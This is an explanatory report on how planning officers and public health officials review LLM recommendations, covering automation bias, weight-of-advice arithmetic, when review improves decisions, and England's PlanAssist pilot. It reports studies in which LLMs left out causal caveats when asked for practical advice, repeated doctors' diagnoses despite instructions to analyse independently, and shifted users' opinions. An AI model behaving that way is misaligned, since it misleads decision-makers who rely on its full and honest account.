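# Human oversight of AI-informed planning and public health decisions: when experts should still judge model recommendations

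## The decisions, the tools and the meaning of automation bias

Human oversight of an AI-informed decision means that a software system recommends a decision and a person accountable for the result makes it. In planning and public health, the system is increasingly a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, summarise documents and draft recommendations. Suppose a planning officer, who assesses building applications for a council, opens the file on a loft conversion. It holds drawings, the history of the site, the council's policies and eleven comments from neighbours. With the file is a page written by an LLM that recommends approval, with a box below for the officer's signature. She can sign now, or she can first read the file and form her own view, in which case the page has saved her little time.

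Much depends on how good the page is and whether she is likely to trust it more than she should. Both questions are easier to understand if you know roughly what these officials decide and how.

### Who decides in planning

In England, local councils decide most planning applications. Council officers decide 96% of applications under powers delegated by elected councillors, according to *The National Scheme of Delegation*, a briefing by the law firm Foot Anstey. That share has been stable since 2014. A case officer usually writes a report on the relevant factors and recommends approval or refusal, and a senior officer approves the recommendation if they agree with it, according to Doncaster Council's *Planning decisions*. Larger or more contentious schemes go to a committee. Brent Council's committee has eight councillors, who also consider an officer's report and recommendation before deciding.

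Long before LLMs arrived, the person making the decision often worked from someone else's recommendation. When an LLM writes the recommendation instead of a colleague, a senior officer can no longer ask the writer what they noticed on the site visit, because the LLM didn't make one.

More decisions will also soon depend on the officer's check. Each authority used to choose which cases went to committee, according to an explanatory memorandum from the UK Parliament. Regulations that start on 31 October 2026 replace those local choices with a national scheme. Officers must decide every householder application (a request to alter a home, such as with an extension or loft conversion). They also decide other types of application, unless these meet set criteria and two gatekeepers agree to send them to committee. The gatekeepers are usually the head of planning and the committee chair, according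 to the March 2026 ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

The officer assesses a proposal using the council's local plan, national policy, the drawings, advice from specialists such as highway engineers, and neighbours' written comments. Under English law, the decision must follow the local plan unless other relevant considerations support a different decision. The government's guidance, *Determining a planning application*, gives a limit of 13 weeks for major developments unless the applicant agrees in writing to a longer period. The local plan, which sets out where homes, shops and roads may go over about fifteen years, takes longer to prepare. Officers draft it, the public comments, an independent inspector examines it and the full council votes to adopt it.

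An applicant can appeal against a refusal to a planning inspector, who looks at the merits afresh. A neighbour who objects to an approval can only ask a court whether the council acted lawfully. A wrong refusal is therefore easier to correct than a wrong approval, which usually stands and allows the extension to be built.

### Decisions about whole populations

Ministers, chief medical officers and local directors of public health make decisions for whole populations. They may have to decide whether an outbreak has begun, who gets a scarce vaccine first, or how many nurses a region should train. A doctor can examine a patient, ask what she wants, watch how she responds and change the treatment the next week. An official who allocates vaccines meets almost none of the people affected, works from late and incomplete reports, and rarely learns what a different allocation would have done. Those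 people have no simple right to appeal the decision on its merits, and scrutiny by legislatures, courts, inquiries and the press comes only afterwards.

These differences change the consequences of an LLM's mistake. *Large Language Models at Population Scale* (2026), a survey of 192 papers, contrasts a clinical system that invents a fact, which may affect one patient, with a false epidemic alert, which can affect a population. The evidence is also more varied than a patient's notes, and includes social media posts, case counts, wastewater samples and relatives' accounts of how someone died. An acceptable decision also has to work for groups who speak different languages and use different health services. Research on this is limited, since 80.7% of the surveyed papers used only English-language data.

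### Summaries, drafts and recommended decisions

An LLM can summarise a file for an official. It can draft a document that the official will issue in her own name, such as a committee report or a public notice about an outbreak. It can also recommend a decision, such as "approve", "refuse" or "declare". England already has a planning tool that recommends decisions on home extensions.

A summary can do harm even though it proposes nothing. Suppose forty neighbours comment on a proposed house. Thirty-nine write about parking, and one, a retired engineer, writes that a culvert under the garden floods every winter. A summary stating that residents are mainly concerned about parking is accurate, but an officer who relies on it may think hard about parking and then approve a house on top of the culvert, even though she used her own judgement throughout. She can read a recommendation and disagree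 with it, but she can't tell from this summary that the flooding was left out.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, measured one omission of this sort by testing OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on six scenarios. Each scenario presented a correlation and a flaw, such as a missing control group, that ruled out any causal conclusion. The models avoided causal claims in 92% to 100% of answers when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when prompted for practical advice on the same figures. When prompted for a concrete recommendation or a supporting rationale, they remained cautious in one response in 200. Adding a one-sentence follow-up that asked them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases, so the models were able to give the warning but had left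 it out.

The scenarios concerned companies adopting generative AI, and the exact rates may well differ for housing or vaccines. Still, the finding suggests that a health official who types "what should we do about this?" may get a less careful account of the data than one who types "what does this show?", and she won't be able to tell from the answer.

Drafting with AI can also influence what people think. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, cites an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their text and the opinions they held moved towards those the chatbot suggested.

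### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy justifies, and to discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of mistake. The first, an error of commission, is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, a planning officer might approve an extension because an LLM recommended approval, even though the drawings in the file show that it would block a neighbour's only window. A public health official might declare an outbreak because of an LLM's alert, even though the laboratory has noted that the spike is a backlog of old results.

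An error of omission occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The engineer's comment about the culvert is an example from planning. In public health, an official might overlook a cluster of meningitis because the weekly LLM summary does not mention it, even though a letter from a local doctor describing three cases is in the same folder.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. Without the letter, the official would have made a mistake but shown no bias. They also distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, which they treat as close to negligence, the person never consults the contrary evidence. In the strong form, which they treat as deference to the machine's authority, she knows of the evidence and follows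 the system anyway. More time, or a rule that the officer must open the drawings, might prevent the weak form, but neither will do much for someone who has looked at the drawings and concluded that the LLM must be right.

They add that when an employer sets an unreasonable workload, the resulting errors may not count as automation bias. An overstretched planning officer with five minutes per file has no real chance to check anything, and calling her biased blames her for errors caused by her workload.

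The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They attributed much of it to attention, because people watch a system less closely when other tasks compete for their time. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, centred on software that advises doctors, also found over-reliance.

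Those systems were mostly alarms, checklists and diagnostic aids with narrow purposes. Bengio and colleagues report evidence of automation bias in decisions made with newer AI tools, including medical diagnosis, and say that evidence from tasks using generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. One example is an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants. But the size of the effect and how long it lasts seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions. Bengio and colleagues are less pessimistic about remedies than the 2010 review, citing research in which making people think slowly and deliberately countered some of the mental shortcuts involved. Researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems at work, so it is unclear how far these findings apply in a council office.

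It is uncertain whether LLMs cause more automation bias than older software did. Their fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than the output warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Recommended decisions may invite more deference than summaries, since according to Parasuraman and Manzey the bias tends to grow when a system proposes a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis. Summaries carry a greater risk of hiding information the user needs.

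### Algorithm aversion

People also make the reverse mistake of abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduces this tendency with the example of a driver who isn't bothered by picking a slow route herself but may stop using her satnav if it picks one.

In the first of the five studies, 361 people acted as a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past students had done. Depending on their group, they first saw 15 forecasts alongside the true results, made by themselves, by a statistical model, or by both. A control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People made 15% to 29% more error on the student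 task, and nearly twice as much on a second task about airline passengers. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts and results chose it less often. In three of the four studies that tested this, the effect was clear even among people who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, but seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

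Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it needs some caution, but it suggests that aversion may be strongest among people whose judgement the model might replace, who would seem to include professional planners and epidemiologists. However, participants saw the correct answer after each forecast, which planning officers rarely do. Officers are more likely to learn of an LLM's error through one embarrassing case, which is a poor sample of its work.

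Aversion to AI is not universal either. Lu and colleagues later pooled many such experiments, and MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports their conclusion that people prefer AI only when they both think it more capable than a human and see no need for a personal touch. The same official could therefore over-trust an LLM on a calculation and under-trust it on a family's request for an extension.

### Measuring how far a person moves

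Researchers measure deference with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say a health planner estimates that a district needs 40 more nurses. An LLM advises 60, and she settles on 53. The LLM's figure was 20 higher than hers and she moved up by 13, so the weight is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

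People usually move less than that towards advice from humans. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it was flattering. The description was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice overall. A supplier's description of an LLM could therefore change how much an official relies on it, even if the LLM stays the same.

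An average weight can mislead because different behaviours can produce the same figure. The mean of about 0.3 that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) gives as typical could come from people who always move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from people who adopt it whole three times in ten and otherwise ignore it. The measure also needs a first estimate, which an officer who reads the LLM's page before opening the file never makes. It does not suit a choice between approve and refuse, which has no halfway point. When the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. People may be less careful in these cases, since research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

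Giving advice a high weight is a mistake only if the advice does not warrant it. Suppose the district turns out to need 62 nurses. The planner's final estimate of 53 is then nine short, and she would have done better to accept the LLM's 60. If the district needs 42, the same weight of 0.65 increased her error from 2 nurses to 11. The right weight depends on how accurate each estimate tends to be and on whether their errors tend to be correlated.

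Officials should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behaviour and is separate from trust, since people sometimes act on advice from a system they doubt. A department learns little about whether reliance is appropriate from its acceptance rate alone. An officer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations has a perfect record if the five she rejected were the only wrong ones, but if the LLM was right in only 80 cases, she has approved at least 15 wrong recommendations.

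## How much weight a recommendation deserves in principle

When a model recommends a quantity, such as the number of nurses a district needs, a short formula gives the best weight for that recommendation. It uses the typical size of the expert's and the model's errors and the correlation between those errors. A choice between approving and refusing needs a different calculation.

### Combining two estimates

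Suppose a health planner and an LLM each estimate the nurses needed in many districts. Neither is biased, so each one's overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the long run. Let h and m be the standard deviations of the planner's and the model's errors, which measure the typical size of each. Let r be the correlation between the two errors. If r is 0, knowing that the planner overestimated doesn't help predict whether the model did too. If r is 1, the two errors always rise and fall together.

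The planner puts a weight w on the model's figure and the remaining 1 − w on her own. The average squared error of the combined figure is then

w²·m² + (1 − w)²·h² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·h·m

The first two terms come from each one's own errors, and the third from the mistakes they share. The total is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

w·m² − (1 − w)·h² + (1 − 2w)·r·h·m = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the best weight:

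weight on the model = (h² − r·h·m) ÷ (h² + m² − 2·r·h·m)

The economists Bates and Granger set out this way of combining forecasts in 1969. As an example, they combined two statistical models' forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces this example.

Suppose the planner is typically wrong by 10 nurses and the LLM by 5. If their errors are unrelated, the LLM's estimate should get a weight of 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8. The combined estimate is then typically wrong by 4.5 nurses, which is better than either alone, even though the planner's errors are twice as large as the LLM's. The planner who started at 40 and was advised 60 should have settled on 56.

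Now suppose r is 0.5, perhaps because both estimates rely on the same old census. The top and bottom of the fraction both come to 75, so the weight is 1 and the planner should adopt the LLM's figure without adjusting it towards her own. This happens whenever r equals m ÷ h. If r is higher, the weight is greater than 1, which means moving past the model's figure and away from hers.

Small departures from the best weight add little error. With unrelated errors, the planner's actual weight of 0.65 would leave a typical error of 4.8. At the weight of 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice with a neutral description, her typical error would be 6.6, which is much better than she did unaided but worse than if she had copied the LLM. Weighting the two estimates equally would give a typical error of 5.6, still slightly worse than copying.

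Few departments know h, m or r, and estimating them from a short record is risky. Weights that looked optimal on past data often perform poorly on new data, a problem economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The formula also assumes that neither estimate is biased. If the LLM always overestimates by eight nurses, the planner should subtract eight before combining the two estimates. The calculation is most useful as a rough guide. It supports giving more weight to whoever has the better record, and valuing a second estimate more when it comes from different information.

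### Reading the recommendation first

People and machines can make quite different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition systems sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. From answers and confidence ratings, they inferred a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Adding a machine could therefore help a person more than adding a second person, even if the machine was somewhat less accurate than either of them, but only when person and machine performed at similar levels.

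An LLM and a planning officer may make some of the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements can be correlated because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

An officer's estimate correlates even more with the LLM's if she reads the LLM's answer before forming her own view. Suppose the LLM's estimate of 60 nurses includes staff for a clinic that closed last year. A planner who starts with the district's records might arrive at 45 and look for the reason for the difference. If she starts with the LLM's answer, she may well arrive at 58 and take the agreement as confirmation. For most districts, reading the LLM's answer first probably makes her figure more accurate, because the LLM is the better estimator, but it also makes her figure much less useful as an independent check.

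This suggests that she should write down her own estimate first, but a trial with doctors did not find that answering first led to better scores. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and a set of difficult cases. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's opinion and revising. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

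The model alone scored 87% to 90%, which may explain the result. When a model is that much better than the people using it, those who defer to it lose little accuracy, while those who commit to their own answer first may then adjust too little toward the model's. In the nurse example, copying the LLM gives a typical error of 5, while making an independent estimate and then moving 37% of the way toward the LLM's gives 6.6. Estimating first helps only if the planner then gives the model enough weight.

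The trial also found that the model often repeated doctors' diagnoses. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system's instructions required an independent analysis before any comparison, but in 48% of sampled cases the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the prompt left out the doctor's answer. An officer who wants a second opinion from an LLM should therefore leave her own view out of the prompt.

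### When review improves an approve-or-refuse decision

When an officer can only approve or refuse, each override of the model's recommendation either corrects a mistake or creates one.

Suppose the LLM is right with probability p. The reviewer corrects a share d of its wrong recommendations and spoils a share f of its right ones. After her review, the share of correct decisions is p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·d. This is higher than p only if

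(1 − p)·d > p·f

The reviewer must correct more errors than she introduces. The table shows what this requires, per 1,000 applications, if she wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations.

| LLM's accuracy (p) | Wrong recommendations | Right ones she spoils | Share of errors she must catch (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | more than 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 45 | more than 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 47.5 | more than 0.95 |
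| 0.97 | 30 | 48.5 | impossible |

A careful officer who improves the results of a mediocre system would worsen those of a very good one, because she would make about as many mistakes of her own but have fewer of the system's errors to catch.

Doctors reviewing an LLM's answers have corrected too few of its errors to match its accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The model was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, so d was 0.34. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so f was 0.10. At that f, they would have had to correct 73% of the model's errors to match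 its accuracy. Their own accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers, but remained below the model's.

In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the right one. Doctors were also worse at resisting bad advice when it looked well supported. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

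Given this condition, a council with a very accurate LLM may still have reason to review some applications, because the average can hide a group on which the model is poor. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applications are plain rear extensions, on which the LLM is right 98% of the time, and 100 involve listed buildings, on which it is right 60% of the time. An officer who catches half of all errors and spoils 5% of right answers would correct 29 decisions and spoil 47 if she reviewed everything, but would correct 20 and spoil 3 if she reviewed only the listed buildings.

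The condition also counts every mistake equally, but in planning a wrong approval is harder to undo than a wrong refusal. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm, an officer checking recommendations to approve at p = 0.95 needs to catch only about 10% of the errors instead of 95%. So a council needs to know how often its LLM is right, where it tends to fail, and which failures matter most.

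### The argument for deferring

The argument that experts should defer to a mechanical rule is much older than LLMs. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how patients or prisoners would fare. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines it. The methods differ only in how they combine the information, so a formula could include a psychiatrist's impressions of a patient.

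Meehl had about 20 studies, and they strongly favoured the formulas. In a 1996 preface to the book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he reported that no more than 5% of the 136 studies then available favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, also concludes that the evidence has supported him.

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even simple sums giving every relevant factor the same weight often beat expert judgement. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert may be tired or still thinking about the last case. In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl considered a compromise in which experts see the formula's answer and override it when they have reason to. They concluded that experts find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections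 outnumber their right ones. The review condition therefore fails here, as it did for the doctors in the skin study.

Not all of this evidence applies to LLMs. The formulas in Meehl's comparisons were fitted to records of similar cases with known outcomes, whereas a council may adopt an LLM that nobody has tested on that council's planning applications. An LLM can also be inconsistent. Everett and colleagues saw an LLM give different doctors different diagnoses for the same case.

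More direct evidence comes from studies in which a model alone outperformed people who were using it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential example, though the technology is now outdated. In late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work on up to six cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30 points, and the researchers had carefully developed the model's prompt while the doctors wrote their own.

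Everett and colleagues used the same six cases with a version of the model that compared its reasoning with the doctor's. The gap between assisted doctors and the model nearly closed, but the doctors did not overtake it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in another trial, on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 also scored higher than those without it, but not reliably higher than GPT-4 alone.

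The pattern extends beyond medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, as a planning officer does.

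The results depended on whether the AI or the person performed better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with the person alone. In one experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks, people were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

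Most of those systems predate current LLMs, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which repeated the analysis for generative AI using 420 papers, still found a loss. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its existence, because AI agents did the searching and data extraction with small human checks, and only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the AI alone.

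Two findings suggest how people might do better. In the 2026 analysis, combinations performed better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A council could have the LLM check measurements against policy while the officer visits the site, instead of having both judge the whole application. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found somewhat better results in studies where people were told how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Both findings are correlations across different experiments, and the second would be hard to apply in planning, where an officer may never learn whether an approval was a mistake.

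### When the model alone is not a real option

In a large Oxford study, LLMs assessed medical problems better on their own than people did when using them, which at first looks like further support for deferring to the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. On where to seek help, the models were right in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

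In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out details the model needed. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many people then left it out of their final answer. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

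So the 94.9% figure describes a model given a complete case written by doctors. Neither patients nor planning applications arrive with one. Someone has to notice that the drawings omit a neighbour's window, or that the case counts stopped arriving on Friday, before a model can take it into account. Deferring to "the model alone" makes sense only when the information it receives is as complete as in the test that established its accuracy. However, the study's participants were members of the public using models that are now old, and a planning officer would probably write a better prompt.

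### The argument for overruling

The best reason to override a formula, as Meehl himself described, is a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you hear that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the equation, because broken legs are too rare to be included in it, but this one is certain and settles the question.

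A planning officer has a broken-leg case if she visits the site and finds that the "store room" next door is a bedroom whose only window faces the proposed wall. A feeling that the extension looks too big doesn't count, since the LLM had the dimensions. Given the warning from Dawes, Faust and Meehl about false exceptions, an officer who wants to override the recommendation should be able to name the fact, say how she knows it and explain why the LLM did not have it. She can often add the fact to the file and run the model again. This reason for overriding weakens as models receive more photographs, records and sensor data, but better reasoning alone won't weaken it much, because the model would still lack facts that nobody has recorded.

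*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues more broadly that models cannot provide the certainty that a decision about one patient demands, because they learn from populations, and that clinical judgement has to fill the gap. But a doctor is also uncertain about the individual, and a doctor's experience also comes from other people. If a model is right about 95% of similar patients and a doctor about 85%, a new patient is better off with the model's answer unless something sets that patient apart from the others.

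Toma and Yusupov have a stronger point about unusual cases. Models do worst on cases that were rare in their training data, so automating the routine work leaves people with the hardest decisions and deprives them of practice. In terms of the review condition, a reviewer's d could fall just when the remaining errors take more skill to catch. Toma and Yusupov don't measure this effect, but their argument gives a department reason to have officers decide some ordinary cases unaided.

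A shared model can also repeat the same error in many places. A planning officer with a blind spot about basement flats affects only the cases on her desk. If two hundred councils use one LLM with that blind spot, they will all make the same bad decisions about basement flats, even if the total number of mistakes falls. Using a second model as a check may not help much, since the image-recognition systems in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were strongly correlated with each other. The people in the study were just as strongly correlated, though, so a profession can have shared blind spots too. A supplier can also fix a fault in one system more easily than a council can retrain hundreds of officers.

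An officer reviewing a single file can't see such a pattern. Someone has to compare many decisions to find it, for example by auditing a random sample every month and breaking the results down by type of home and neighbourhood. Shared errors are therefore a good reason for auditing, but they don't justify overriding any particular recommendation. As models improve, they will make fewer of these errors, but each error will spread further if more councils adopt the same few models.

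Some disagreements are about values rather than accuracy. An LLM might correctly predict that an extension will block forty minutes of a neighbour's winter sun and give a family a bedroom for a disabled child, but people can still disagree about whether the bedroom is worth the lost light. They can also disagree about whether scarce vaccine should go first to the people most likely to die or to those most likely to spread the disease. Recommendations on such questions have no value of p, because there are no agreed right answers to count, so they need a different kind of test.

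The objection is easy to overuse, because many disputes that sound like matters of value are partly about facts. The officer might reasonably accept the LLM's estimate of the lost sunlight and still decide for herself how much it matters. Her personal preferences have no special authority either, since she is supposed to apply the priorities that elected councillors adopted in the local plan. This argument holds even if models become very good at predicting what a committee would choose, because accurate predictions don't give a model the committee's right to decide.

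The remaining reason to involve a person is accountability. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved at all, ethical and legal reasons aside, if she could do best by always following the AI. In government those ethical and legal reasons matter a lot, and they matter just as much when models become more accurate. A resident who loses her light can demand an explanation from an officer, and councillors can question that officer and change the policy. The law may also require a person to decide.

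Accountability is a reason to keep a person in charge, but not a reason for her to disagree with the model. An officer who understands a sound recommendation, checks the facts it depends on and accepts it can answer for the decision as well as one who rejects it. If she rubber-stamps it, signing without examining the case, she can't explain the decision. An officer who overrides a sound recommendation just to show her independence can't explain her decision any better, and she has also made it worse.

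## England's tool for recommending decisions on home extensions

In May 2026, planning officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing an AI system that recommends whether to approve a home extension. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are building the system, Augmented Planning Decisions, for the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). The contract is worth £8.2 million, according to the government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). Bidders had to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts assessed, as MHCLG explains in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026).

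Since 31 October 2026, DeepMind has promoted a planning tool called PlanAssist, which is almost certainly the same system as the unnamed prototype it described in June. Owen Larter and David Thacker of DeepMind wrote both the June post, *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), and the October post, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026). Both posts describe a tool that DeepMind developed with the UK government to speed up householder applications, and both the prototype and PlanAssist had their first trials in three councils.

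### From the drawings to a recommendation

Suppose a family in Barnet applies to add a bedroom above their kitchen. They send the council a form, drawings and photographs, and an officer would normally first check that nothing is missing. The tool does this with Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which can process text, drawings and photographs together. *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (Blake, 2026) reports that the tool compares the documents with the submission requirements and identifies anything missing. It also checks the family's details against local maps, according to two Faculty directors in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026).

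Next, the tool searches for relevant national and local policies and for constraints on the site, such as a protected tree close to the new foundations or a neighbouring house that is listed, meaning that the law protects its historic character. It then assesses whether the proposal complies with each policy and constraint, and cites the policies it used so that the officer can check them.

The tool also summarises earlier decisions on the property and the comments from neighbours. Maltby and Leow say that officers are receiving more complaints than ever, some generated by AI tools. An officer may therefore read an AI summary of complaints that another AI wrote.

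The tool then drafts the officer's report, including reasons and any conditions, such as frosted glass in a side window. It recommends that the council accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it. The officer can click on each part of the analysis to see the information behind it, and can add to, amend or overrule the recommendation.

A draft report that gives reasons for approval already contains a provisional balance of the competing considerations, although MHCLG describes the tool's work as administrative and says that balancing them remains the officer's job. If the draft states that the neighbour's loss of light is acceptable, the officer is reviewing a judgement that the tool has already made. GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) includes an image of an application form stamped in green with "PlanAssist Recommended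 Approval - for planner review". The stamp may only be promotional artwork. If officers see something like it before they open the drawings, they will start from the tool's answer instead of their own.

Blake says officers assess every problem the tool flags, but that doesn't help with problems it fails to flag. Suppose the protected tree is missing from the council's map. The tool finds no tree constraint, so the draft report doesn't mention trees and the officer has no flag to assess. Larter and Thacker say officers review every line the tool generates. An officer could do this carefully and still make this error of omission, unless she notices the tree in a photograph or visits the site.

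### The trials and the time saved

The government wants to cut the time an average householder application takes from eight weeks to four. MHCLG chose three volunteer councils to test the tool first because they have different planning environments and computer systems. In June it said it expected the prototype to change significantly during testing. It planned to decide at the end of the summer whether to extend the tests to nine more councils for a year, though the press release gave a maximum of ten. Blake says the tool is now going to 12 more councils.

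A national rollout could follow in 2027. MHCLG says this depends on the evidence from the tests, although Maltby and Leow wrote in June as if it were already decided.

The main published result is that the tool reduced assessment times by up to 58%. "Up to" usually means the best result, so the average saving was probably smaller. The figure covers the time officers spend on an assessment, while the eight-week target covers how long the applicant waits. An application may need only a few hours of work but spend weeks in a queue or waiting for comments. Saving officers' time could shorten the queue, but councils must still normally give neighbours at least 21 days to comment.

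Officers may also gain less time for other work than MHCLG suggests. MHCLG says that householder and similar applications make up around 70% of a planning officer's workload, but the press release says that householder cases account for nearly 70% of *applications*. A loft conversion takes much less work than a housing estate, so householder cases probably take up less than 70% of officers' hours.

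In the long term, MHCLG wants "near instant processing for routine decisions". The consultation period would prevent this unless the government changed the rules or counted only the time after comments close. The goal is also hard to reconcile with the government's promise that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment, because an officer can't read the report, check its citations and examine the drawings in a few seconds.

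MHCLG also promises that an officer will always be "involved in the decision-making process". On its own, this is a weaker commitment, because an officer who checks only one case in twenty is still involved. For simple rear extensions, checking a sample might be sensible if the tool proves more accurate than the officers. The government would then need to say openly that officers no longer review each case, and the law would have to allow it.

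### Why faster decisions don't show whether officers are checking

A 58% time saving could come from less paperwork, less scrutiny or both. Suppose an officer used to spend three hours on an application finding information and typing it up, and two hours examining the drawings, visiting the site and thinking about the proposal. A 58% cut would reduce her total from five hours to two hours and six minutes.

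The tool might have done nearly all the paperwork, leaving the officer two hours to examine the proposal, as before. Or it might have saved only half the paperwork, perhaps because she had to correct its draft, and she might have cut her examination from two hours to 36 minutes. DeepMind would report the same saving in both cases, and a larger one for an officer who signed every draft unread.

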